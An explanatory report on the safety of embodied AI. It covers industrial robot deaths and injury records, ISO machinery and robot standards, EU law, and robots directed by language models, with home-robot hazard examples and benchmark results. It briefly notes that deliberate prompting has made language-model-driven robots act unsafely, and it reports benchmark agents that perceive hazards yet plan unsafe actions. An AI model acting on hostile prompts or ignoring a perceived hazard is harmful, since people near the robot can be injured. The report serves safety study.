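# Safety risks of embodied AI: single robots, robots working close to people, and groups of robots

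## What embodied AI is and how it can hurt people

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, delivery cart, humanoid, drone or driverless car. Learned software, which engineers trained on data instead of writing every rule by hand, takes in the sensor readings, chooses an action and sends commands to the motors. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, list package delivery, security patrols and elder care among the jobs these systems can already do. Unlike a chatbot, a robot that makes a mistake can physically injure someone, for example by breaking their wrist or pushing them down a flight of stairs.

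Robotics is an older and wider field than embodied AI, and many robots are not embodied AI in this sense. For example, an engineer programs the path of a welding arm in a car plant point by point, and the arm repeats that path for every car body. If a body arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm still follows the same path and misses the place it should weld. By contrast, an arm that receives a camera image and the sentence "put the cup in the sink", and uses a trained neural network to work out the movements, is embodied AI. Some embodied AI also involves no physical robot. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that researchers also study embodied AI in simulation, where there is no machine to hurt anyone.

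The shift from rule-based robots to embodied AI was gradual. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the fixed trajectories and hand-written rules of the 1980s, through learned components that did one job, such as recognising objects, to systems of the 2010s that map sensor readings straight to actions. Since about 2020, developers have added large language and image models on top of these systems to interpret instructions and plan. Perlo and colleagues concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing. The change still matters for safety because the old rule-based machines were predictable, which allowed engineers to validate them systematically.

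### From a small error to a large movement

An embodied AI system runs in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, and perception software turns the measurements into an estimate of what is where. A decision layer picks an action, a control layer converts it into motor commands, and the machine moves. The sensors then measure the changed scene, and the loop repeats, usually many times a second. New measurements correct most errors, but an error is dangerous when the machine acts on it faster than the loop can correct it.

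An example with invented figures shows how a small perception error can lead to a collision. A delivery robot that weighs 100 kilograms and is 60 centimetres wide is driving down a hospital corridor at 1.5 metres per second. Ahead, a visitor is standing 58 centimetres from a parked trolley, but the perception software estimates the gap at 63 centimetres. The robot is programmed to drive on if the estimated gap is wider than the robot, so it continues at full speed. When it is 70 centimetres from the visitor, its camera takes an image that shows the true width. The software takes 0.3 seconds to process the image and send the brake command, and the robot covers 45 centimetres in that time. The brakes need half a second to stop the robot, which is too long for the remaining 25 centimetres, so it hits the visitor at just under 0.9 metres per second. The collision comes about half a second after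 the camera took the correct image, which is hardly enough time for a nurse to press the emergency stop, even with a hand already on it.

According to Feng and colleagues, the operational difference between embodied and other AI is that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. Ma and colleagues add that perception software rarely passes its uncertainty on to the planner, which is one reason the robot did not slow down. If the planner had received "63 centimetres, give or take six", the robot could have braked early and looked again. They also note that the same command can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another (this one would have done no harm in an empty corridor), and they infer that checking an action once, before the robot carries it out, cannot establish that it is safe.

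### One robot, a robot near people, a group of robots

A single robot working alone is dangerous because of its physical energy, which comes from its mass and speed, the force of its motors, its heat and its charged battery. Engineers can calculate most of this beforehand. At full speed the delivery robot carries about 110 joules, roughly as much as an 11-kilogram sack that has fallen one metre. A fence prevents much of the danger, as long as people stay outside it.

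When a robot works close to people, the harm it can do depends on their bodies and behavior as well as on its energy. A bumper that would hit an adult in the shin may hit a toddler in the face. People also reach across the robot, trip, walk backwards while talking, or grab it for support, and engineers cannot calculate this behavior the way they calculate a braking distance.

Robots in a group also affect one another. The group can jam even when each robot works as its designer intended, and a single wrong map or software update can misdirect all of them at once. Perlo and colleagues describe a hypothetical swarm (many robots that coordinate by local rules, with no central controller) whose members get stuck in a physical logjam and run people over while trying to free themselves. The scenario illustrates emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody programmed into any one robot.

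The nine cases below are all civilian. Two involve a robot acting alone, three involve robots close to people, and four involve groups of robots. Perlo and colleagues also concentrate on civilian uses, though they think military and police robots deserve separate consideration. A weapon may be intended to injure, so preventing accidents would not address all of its risks.

### Hazard, risk and safe state

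Safety engineers use "harm", "hazard" and "risk" in exact senses. Many of their definitions are in ISO 12100, the basic machinery safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition (ISO, 2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. A moving 100 kg robot is the same hazard in a locked, empty hall as in a hospital during visiting hours, but the risk is higher in the hospital because the robot is more likely to hit someone. The standard does not cover damage to property, animals or the environment.

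ISO (2025), a draft revision of the same standard, defines a safety function as a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The emergency stop is an obvious example. A learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions derived from training data, is harder to classify. If a separate scanner reliably stops the robot before it reaches anybody, the policy can err without injuring people. But if only the policy keeps the robot away from people, it serves as a safety function, even if its maker doesn't call it one.

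The safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something has gone wrong. The 2025 draft has no separate entry for the term but uses it in the definition of a guard with an interlock. If someone opens the gate while the machine is running, the interlock triggers a command to bring the machine to a safe state. For the welding arm, that can mean standing still with the power off. A drone that loses power falls out of the air, so its designers have to find another safe state. For several kinds of robot, finding a safe state is a large part of the difficulty of making them safe.

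Safety in the narrow sense concerns faults and accidents. Security concerns deliberate interference, such as an intruder sending false commands. (Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both.) Feng and colleagues show how an accident and an attack can cause the same failure in a robot. An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and make it register an obstacle that does not exist. An unlucky reflection can do the same, and the person in front of the robot is in equal danger. In the draft, ISO similarly counts a cybersecurity breach as another way to trigger a hazardous event, not as a new hazard. The distinction probably still matters for prevention, because attackers, unlike reflections, adapt to new defences.

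### How a risk assessment runs

Under ISO 12100, the designer first sets the machine's limits: what it is for, where it will work, how long it should last, who will be near it, and what misuse is readily predictable, such as a child climbing onto the delivery robot for a ride. Within those limits, the designer identifies the hazards over the machine's whole life, from transport and assembly to scrapping, and estimates how severe the harm from each could be and how probable it is. Often the estimate can only be qualitative because data are lacking. According to the 2025 draft, few or no accidents should not be taken as a sign of low risk. This warning is especially relevant to new kinds of robot.

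If the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a fixed order:

1. **Design.** The designer changes the machine itself. Halving the delivery robot's speed cuts its energy of motion to a quarter, from about 110 joules to 28. IDEC, a manufacturer of industrial controls, stresses that only this step can eliminate a hazard.
2. **Guards and protective devices.** These deal with what design cannot remove. A fence is a guard; a scanner that stops the robot when someone enters a set zone is a protective device.
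3. **Instructions.** Warnings, signs and manuals come last, since they protect only if people read and follow them.

The designer then repeats the assessment, because a safety measure can create a new hazard. For example, hard braking triggered by a scanner may throw the load off the robot. The risk that remains at the end is called the residual risk.

All of this depends on listing the hazardous situations beforehand, and a learned policy makes that list hard to complete. If Ma and colleagues are right that an action's danger depends on physical details the system may not observe, a designer can follow every step and still miss the situation that injures someone. The 2025 draft partly addresses this problem. It lists limits on the use of AI, including the type of training data, among the things designers should consider, and it mentions AI whose behaviour evolves by itself. *EN ISO 12100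 is being revised*, a commentary by IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software, concludes that a later draft will disappoint anyone hoping for specific guidance on AI.

### What a standard is, and how one comes about

A law is binding because a legislature enacted it, and authorities can enforce it. ISO (2026), in its bulletin *ISO Update*, describes an International Standard as the result of an agreement between its member bodies, which are national standards organisations. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The EU Machinery Regulation sets legal requirements for machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. If a manufacturer follows a standard listed for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, the machine gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the requirements the standard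 covers.

ISO's machinery safety standards form three tiers. ISO 12100, the only type-A standard, sets out principles for all machines. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety, such as safety distances, or one type of safeguard. Type-C standards each cover one kind of machine, such as industrial robots in ISO 10218. Where a type-C standard deviates from a type-A or type-B standard, it takes precedence.

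A proposal for a new ISO standard needs a simple majority of the participating members of the responsible committee, and at least five of them must offer experts. A working group then writes a working draft, which the committee studies as a committee draft until it reaches consensus. National members then have twelve weeks to vote on the Draft International Standard, according to ISO's stage codes. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) explains that two thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. A final draft has to pass the same test before ISO publishes the standard. Stricter deadlines, which ISO (2026) announced to its committees in May, took effect on 5 October 2026. A project now has 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to twelve months, and ISO cancels it automatically if it runs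 over.

The revision of ISO 12100 shows how slow it can be to revise a safety standard. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026) reports that CEN, the European standards body, voted against the first draft, and that both CEN and ISO voted against the second. One unresolved dispute is over "tolerable risk". The French labour ministry objected that a diagram in the draft would let designers stop at a tolerable level of risk and bypass the risk reduction that the Machinery Regulation requires. The third draft kept the diagram. Voting on that draft closed on 15 September 2026, according to Certifico, an Italian trade site, which also warns that the regulation could take effect without a type-A standard to go with it.

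### Functional, physical and behavioural safety

Feng and colleagues divide the history of robot safety into three stages. The first, functional safety, developed with industrial robots and covers failures and defects, such as a dead sensor or a fault in the brake software. Its methods are hazard analysis, duplicate components, and a required level of reliability for each safety function. The second, physical safety, arrived with robots that share a workspace with people. Contact may be part of normal operation for these robots, so ISO/TS 15066 sets limits based on how much force and pressure a body can take.

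Behavioural safety is the most recent stage, and driverless cars prompted it. The hazard comes from the system's decisions in surroundings it only partly observes, and can arise even when every component works. Engineers have much less settled guidance for this than for a failing brake. Feng and colleagues name UL 4600, ISO 21448 and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 as the main reference points and say the field's standards are still forming.

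Each stage adds to the earlier ones. The delivery robot needs working brakes (functional safety). It must also be slow enough, and its front soft enough, that a collision does little damage (physical safety). In the corridor, though, the brakes worked as designed, and the robot hit the visitor because its software steered it into a gap that was two centimetres too narrow.

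## The fenced industrial robot arm

In January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. The machine weighed a ton and fetched parts from a high storage rack. In a later appeal ruling, Judge Sullivan wrote that Williams had entered the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* gives a slightly different account, in which the robot was working too slowly and Williams was fetching a part himself. The robot's arm hit him in the head and killed him instantly. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for another 30 minutes.

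Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. They argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and the jury awarded them $10 million. A warning noise might have saved him, but the more basic problem was that nothing cut the robot's power when a person entered the space it moved in.

Williams's robot had no learned software, and most of the robots in the accident records below probably had none either. Some newer arms use trained neural networks, for example to pick jumbled parts out of a bin. A fence works equally well for both kinds because it keeps people out of reach whatever the arm does.

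### What the accident records contain

Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to check that a robot had been involved. Of the 41 deaths he found from 1992 to 2017, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 happened when a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the worker. Robots serving die-casting and injection-moulding machines were the most common type, with six deaths, followed by welding robots and automated forklifts with four each.

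At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Of the 17 cases with a description of the maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true share of deaths during maintenance may well be higher. Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that, and Layne thinks fuller descriptions in later years may explain the difference.

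In *Robotics research in other industries*, Carr (2023) takes the total of 41 deaths as evidence that traditional robots have a good safety record. That is fewer than two deaths a year, and the yearly number stayed roughly level while yearly robot installations worldwide grew eightfold. But the census doesn't record how many people worked near robots or for how long, so the risk per worker is unknown. Layne also believes his keywords missed some deaths. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, twenty more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne's stricter check of each case may account for part of the gap.

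*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers injuries that people survived, using the severe injury reports that employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures. Many of these mobile robots come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4.

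Employers have to report an injury only if it leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. The reports also exclude states that run their own safety programmes. Federal OSHA covers about half of US workers, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). Michigan, one of the excluded states, had six of the 41 deaths in Layne's study, tied with Ohio for the most of any state, so the 77 accidents probably leave out a good part of the car industry.

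The largest and newest dataset also covers milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 87 per cent involving fixed robots. Most were for minor injuries, and 85 per cent of the workers needed only medical care or at most a week off work. Not all of the injuries came from a moving arm. About a fifth were strains, for example from lifting robot parts, and another tenth were slips, trips and falls. In 202 claims, the robot had no power.

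Yearly claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. The evidence for this is weak, because they had no reliable count of workers and so could not calculate a claim rate. Their data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. They classed three quarters of the claims as "collaborative" based on shared tasks such as welding and material handling, not on whether the robots were designed to touch people.

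Records from outside the US are consistent with US records on where accidents happen. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, a Korean study, covers 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, over 95 per cent of them in manufacturing. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), a network analysis of 303 accident reports, attributes more than 60 per cent to unexpected activation, meaning that the robot started when the worker thought it would stay still. Sensor and signal errors were more frequent in the later reports, and they may matter more as robots rely on cameras and learned perception.

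### Fence, gate, stop and lock

The usual protection for an industrial arm has four parts. In an invented example, an arm lifts hot castings out of a press and puts them on a conveyor. It can reach 2.5 metres in any direction, and a steel fence surrounds the whole area.

**The fence** keeps people out and may also have to stop a casting that flies out of the gripper. It has to be high enough that nobody can reach over it and far enough from the arm that nobody can reach the arm through the mesh. The conveyor opening also needs protection, because a person may be able to crawl through it.

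**The interlocked gate** lets workers in. Opening it triggers a switch that stops the arm, but the arm needs time to slow down. Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the switch, controller and brakes together take 0.6 seconds to stop the arm, the person covers 0.96 metres in that time, so the gate has to be about a metre beyond the arm's reach. If the factory has no room for this, the designer can fit a lock that holds the gate shut until the arm has stopped.

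Opening the gate triggers a **protective stop**. The controller can cut power to the motors at once, or bring the arm to a controlled stop and then cut power. In some designs the motors keep their power while a separate safety circuit checks that the arm stays still. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, since somebody may still be inside. A worker has to press a reset button outside the fence, from a spot with a clear view of the cell, and then give a separate start command.

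**Lockout** protects people who go in to do maintenance. The worker shuts the machine down, switches off its energy supplies at the isolators and padlocks each isolator. Compressed air, springs and raised loads can still move parts without electricity, so the worker also releases or blocks that energy, then tries to start the machine to check that it stays off. Each person working inside has their own padlock and keeps the key. US law requires this procedure for most servicing work.

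An open gate gives much weaker protection than lockout because it only pauses the robot, and a colleague who thinks the cell is empty may close the gate and press reset. Some work inside the fence needs power, such as teaching the arm a new path. For that, the robot has a slow mode limited to 250 millimetres per second, and the technician holds a three-position switch on the control unit. The arm moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician lets go or clenches the switch in fright.

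OSHA's *Robotics* page lists a case that shows the danger of entering without lockout. A worker went into a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. Layne adds that the worker had not shut off the power. NIOSH investigated the death in 1984 and published an alert whose recommendations included having a second worker present who could turn the robot off.

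### Why people get hurt inside the fence

If the fence is intact, the arm can reach only people inside it, and people usually go inside because something has gone wrong. OSHA notes that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when the worker may be within the robot's working range.

Clearing a fault can start the robot. Suppose a casting sticks on the conveyor and blocks a light sensor, and the arm stops because its program can't continue until the sensor clears. A worker who thinks the robot is off climbs in and pulls the casting free. This clears the sensor, and the arm immediately swings to its next position. In one death that Layne describes, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform hit the worker. In another, an injection-moulding machine began its automatic cycle while the worker was on top of the robot looking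 for tools.

Lockout would have prevented the imagined accident with the casting, but following it every time takes discipline. A jam may take twenty seconds to clear, while a full lockout takes several minutes and stops production. If the line jams ten times a shift, workers are probably tempted to skip it. Lockout is sometimes missed even where people know robots well. According to an OSHA report copied by RecallCheck, an engineer at a Cincinnati site of the robot manufacturer ABB lost a fingertip in April 2025 while clearing a faulted line, and the machine was not locked out.

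A worker who correctly locks out one robot cell can also be hit by a neighbouring robot that can reach into it. Wanda Holbrook was inspecting faulty machinery in a Michigan plant when a different robot hit her in the head and killed her. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* reports that her husband's lawsuit alleged the robot should never have been able to enter the area where she was working.

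Learned software may make it harder to predict when a waiting robot will move. A technician can check a fixed program to see which signal the arm is waiting for, but an arm that uses a neural network to decide when to retry a failed grip may move unexpectedly. Lockout works just as well on such an arm, because a motor without power can't carry out any command.

### Why cutting the power works for this robot

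An arm bolted to the floor doesn't need power to stay upright. Most industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes in their joints that need electricity to stay open. When the power goes off, whether because somebody pressed the emergency stop or a cable broke, the springs close the brakes and the arm stops. This doesn't depend on the software, the sensors or a working power supply. A humanoid may fall over when it loses power, and a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover robots of that kind.

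A gripper that holds a casting by suction may drop it when the pump stops, so it needs a valve or a mechanical clamp that keeps hold without power. An arm moving at full speed also travels some distance before the brakes stop it. If the arm has pinned someone, closing the brakes keeps that person trapped. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move the joints without motor power, so rescuers can free the person.

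### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 has two parts because an industrial arm is not a finished machine when it leaves the factory. Part 1 requires the manufacturer to give the robot an emergency stop, a protective stop, limits on speed and range of movement, and the slow mode and three-position switch for people working inside the fence. The manufacturer must also state how far and for how long the arm keeps moving after a stop command. That stopping time would account for part of the 0.6 seconds in the gate calculation.

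Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that builds the arm into a working cell with a gripper, conveyor and fence. The integrator has to assess the risks of the whole application, because the same arm is much more dangerous holding a knife than a cardboard box. The integrator then chooses the safeguards, works out the safety distances and tests the finished cell. Part 2 also includes the contact limits for arms that may touch a worker.

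A gate switch protects people only if it works, so engineers grade safety functions by reliability. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), each with a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a gate contact welds shut and signals "closed" even when the gate is open.

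| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit, for a cell running 6,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | under 2 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 17 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 56 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 167 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | about 1,700 years |

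The designer chooses the level a function needs by judging how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. In the casting cell, the arm could kill someone and moves too fast to dodge, but workers enter only a few times a shift, so the required level is d. It would be e if workers were exposed most of the time.

The electronics also have to detect faults. At level d, designers typically use two separate channels, such as two contacts on the gate wired to two inputs. If one contact welds shut, the other still stops the robot, and the controller detects the mismatch and prevents a restart. A thousand cells at the upper limit of level d would still have about six dangerous failures a year in total. A failure can injure someone only if they rely on the gate before anyone finds the fault.

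These figures suit switches and relays, which wear out more or less at random. They are hard to apply to a neural network that recognises people. If the network fails to detect a worker in a dark jacket against a dark wall, it may fail every time that worker stands there. The failure rate is also hard to measure by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a function has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of realistic operation without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot, running day and night, over 340 years. Retraining the network could also make the old results irrelevant.

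### What changed in 2025

ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions. Under the old edition, safety functions generally had to meet level d with a two-channel structure, unless a risk assessment showed that something else was appropriate. The new edition sets the required performance for each safety function separately. It also divides robots into two classes, with less demanding requirements for small, slow arms that can exert little force.

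The new Part 2 incorporates the rules for shared workspaces that ISO had published separately in ISO/TS 15066. It uses "collaborative" to describe applications, not robots, because an arm that can work safely beside a person when its gripper is empty can still cut them if the integrator attaches a blade.

The standard's cybersecurity requirements are also new. Manufacturers and integrators have to assess whether someone could cause harm by interfering with the robot, and protect it if so. In the casting cell, an attacker could raise the arm's speed limit. The arm would then take longer to stop, and a worker who opened the gate could reach it while it was still moving, even though the fence and gate switch were working properly. The standard leaves most technical details to specialised security standards, such as the IEC 62443 series for industrial control systems.

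### The law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive in January 2027. Several of its provisions cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must assess hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops after sale. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. The machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. An accident investigator could use this data to check what an arm's software had detected before it moved, which nobody could do for Williams's robot.

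If a component has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning and ensures a safety function, the manufacturer can't certify it alone, and an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The same applies to a learned safety system built into a machine, though the notified body then assesses only that system. An arm that uses a neural network to pick castings while an ordinary gate switch protects people would not need this assessment, but it probably would if a neural network detected people and controlled when the arm had to stop. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learned software out of safety functions.

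Many neural networks learn only during development, and the manufacturer freezes them before sale. The wording leaves it debatable whether a frozen network is "self-evolving", since its behaviour came from training but no longer changes. A narrow reading would let some learned safety functions avoid the independent assessment, even though a frozen network can fail to detect a worker just as easily as one that is still learning.

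The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs an independent assessment. Duties for high-risk AI include managing the quality of training data, keeping logs and allowing human oversight. The original Act covered machinery in this way, so a learned system that stops a robot could fall under both laws. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for AI in such products to 2 August 2028. It also appears to leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation and let the European Commission add AI requirements there, so that manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice.

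## A robot directed by a language model

A robot that fetches things in a kitchen works without the fence that surrounds a factory arm. Its owner may ask it for almost anything, so engineers can't program a path for each task in advance. Many developers instead use a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and often images, to turn a request into movement. They do this in two main ways, which differ in where an engineer can place a safety check.

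### From a sentence to a movement

Imagine a home robot with a wheeled base and one arm. Its owner, sitting on the sofa, tells it, "Bring the tea to the table."

In a **planner design**, a language model chooses the steps of a task. Engineers give the robot a fixed set of skills, such as driving to a named place, grasping an object and putting it down. The model receives the request, the list of skills and an image or description of the room. It returns a plan, such as "drive to the counter, grasp the mug, drive to the table, put the mug down". Conventional software then works out the path and joint angles for each step and moves the robot.

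SayCan, a Google system from 2022, chose each step by multiplying the language model's estimate of how useful a skill would be for the request by the estimated chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot was. Neither estimate measured danger. For example, if the mug is across the room, "grasp the mug" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for chance of success, giving 0.06. "Drive to the counter" might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot would choose to drive.

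In a **vision-language-action (VLA) design**, one neural network takes the camera images and the instruction and outputs the movements directly. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, divides each component of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves forward, into 256 steps. It outputs the step numbers much as a chatbot outputs words. The arm makes a small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the network runs again. The network outputs only a stream of commands, such as "two centimetres left, one down, gripper closed", with no plan in words.

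Some newer systems combine a planning model with a VLA. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is a planning model that leaves motor control to a VLA. Developers declare the VLA or a navigation program as a tool, and the planner calls it when needed (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). The planner in *VoLo* (2026) can also switch between a VLA and simpler grasping and placing routines if one isn't working.

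All of these systems allow checks on the request and on the motor commands, for example a speed limit. A planner design also produces a readable plan, so software can compare each step with safety rules before the robot moves. A pure VLA design produces no such plan, and a command such as "two centimetres left" doesn't show whether the gripper is moving a mug towards a vase or a child. In a combined system, software can at least check the call "put the mug on the table", but not how the VLA will carry it out.

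The room can also change while the robot is planning. *VoLo* holds the robot still if the planner has to keep reasoning mid-task. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is moving, and Hansen and Xu present the lack of "stop-and-think" pauses as an advantage. Planning while moving probably makes the robot more useful, but the robot may then act on an outdated decision.

### Why a text filter misses the danger

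A robot can injure someone by following an instruction that contains nothing a text filter would block. Suppose an owner tells a robot to "bring the tea to the table" just after pouring it. The table is a low coffee table, and a one-year-old is pulling herself up on its edge. The robot puts the mug down ten centimetres from the edge and drives away. The child grabs the mug and scalds her face and chest. The same instruction would have been harmless an hour later, when the tea was cold.

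To prevent this, the robot's software has to connect the facts that the tea is hot, the table is low, and the child can reach it, but the filter receives only the sentence. Feng and colleagues make the general point that text-based guardrails don't verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's body and surroundings. They propose keeping the checks on meaning and context and also checking planned actions against physical constraints. Both kinds of check are necessary, because putting a mug on a table is physically easy and could pass the physical check.

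Refusing a task or stopping partway isn't always safe. According to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), most existing guardrails block unsafe actions and leave the task unfinished, while many household risks require the robot to remove the danger and then finish the job. If the child arrives while the robot is lowering the mug, freezing would leave hot tea in front of her. It would be safer to lift the mug away, put it on the high counter and tell the owner. The safe state of a home robot therefore depends on what it is holding and who is nearby.

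In experiments, deliberate prompting has also made robots directed by language models, including some commercial robots, act unsafely. The tea accident could happen without such prompting, and most of the evidence below concerns ordinary use.

### What the benchmarks have found

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) was an early one for household planners, with 750 tasks in a simulated home. The most cautious system it tested refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks. Using a better language model improved planning but hardly affected safety awareness. These models are now old, so the result is mainly useful as a starting point.

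A robot can also act unsafely after its software has recognised the hazard. AgentSafe, a later benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks, scores perception, planning and execution separately. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that many agents in these tests perceived the hazard but failed to plan and act safely. In the kitchen, the software might label "child beside table" and put the mug there anyway. AgentSafe's scenarios are partly adversarial, so its results don't give a failure rate for normal household use.

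Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks began with questions about safety rather than robot tasks. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues used the original version to test "constitutions", written rules of safe behaviour placed at the start of a model's prompt. Amending the rules automatically raised one constitution's alignment rate from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models of that time, defines alignment as agreement with human judgements of what is safe, so about one answer in five still disagreed with those judgements under the amended rules.

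Some of the questions came from reports of real injuries treated in US hospitals. The general model Gemini 2.0 Flash and the robot planner built from it performed about equally well on these questions. *Gemini Robotics* describes the results as "some initial assurances". That seems fair, because correctly answering a question about hot tea doesn't show that a model would notice the tea while doing another task.

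The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to addressing this problem. Its project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, describes tests that use images and videos of safe scenes becoming unsafe to check whether a model perceives the risk and triggers an intervention. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows an example with a child near an electrical outlet. The model's output identifies electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds into the video as the last moment to intervene.

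The newest scores come from the release of Gemini Robotics ER 2. Google DeepMind published them in a chart, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, transcribed them for eesel, a company that sells customer-service AI:

| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity, 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
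| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The older Gemini planner was only a few months old but did much worse than two general-purpose models, so training a model for robotics evidently doesn't make it safe by default. The choice of model mattered far more here than in *SafeAgentBench*, though the tests are different. Safety instruction following measures whether a model keeps to physical constraints in its reasoning. A model could do this almost perfectly and still miss a hazard that nobody mentioned, such as the tea.

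A score of 93 per cent for detecting people is impressive for a planner but poor for a safety device. At that rate, in a home where somebody comes within a metre of the robot 20 times a day, the planner would misjudge the situation more than once a day. Some of those errors might only cause needless stops, but a gate switch at performance level d, which the casting cell needed, fails dangerously at most once in a million hours.

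The planner may also be too slow. Utomo notes that the model's streaming service accepts one camera image per second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second can be 1.5 metres away in one image and touch the robot before the next. A developer would need a faster sensor on the robot itself to detect the person in time.

Google DeepMind's documents differ somewhat in tone about the planner's role in safety. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the planner can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and calls this a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. On its earlier safety page for Gemini Robotics 1.5, the company warned that the same kind of feature was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical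 work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which could cover much ordinary housework. Together, these documents suggest that the planner can add a layer of protection but shouldn't be the only one.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced with the new models, tests a planner that controls VLA. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits;
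- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- keeping the VLA away from tasks that are impossible or too unlike its training;
- asking a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

These abilities are closer than question answering to what the tea robot needs. Utomo found no ASIMOV-Agentic scores in the launch announcement, which leaves them to a separate technical report.

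Tests of VLAs themselves are at an earlier stage. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests three of them, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on a simulated arm. It builds risk triggers into the tasks and records whether the arm sets one off, even if it completes the task. An arm that delivers a mug but knocks over a knife block on the way would do well on a benchmark that measured only task completion. The two OpenVLA models had extra training on a suite of tasks for the same simulator, so their results are weaker evidence of how they would behave in an unfamiliar kitchen.

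Robots controlled by Google DeepMind's new VLA still often fail at ordinary tasks. According to company figures reported by Utomo, a two-armed Franka robot completed general pick-and-place tasks 74.2 per cent of the time. A humanoid picked objects up from a table 68.4 per cent of the time and from the floor 45.7 per cent of the time. Most failed grasps are harmless, but a robot that drops a mug of hot tea can injure someone even if its earlier decisions were all sensible.

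### What simulation cannot show

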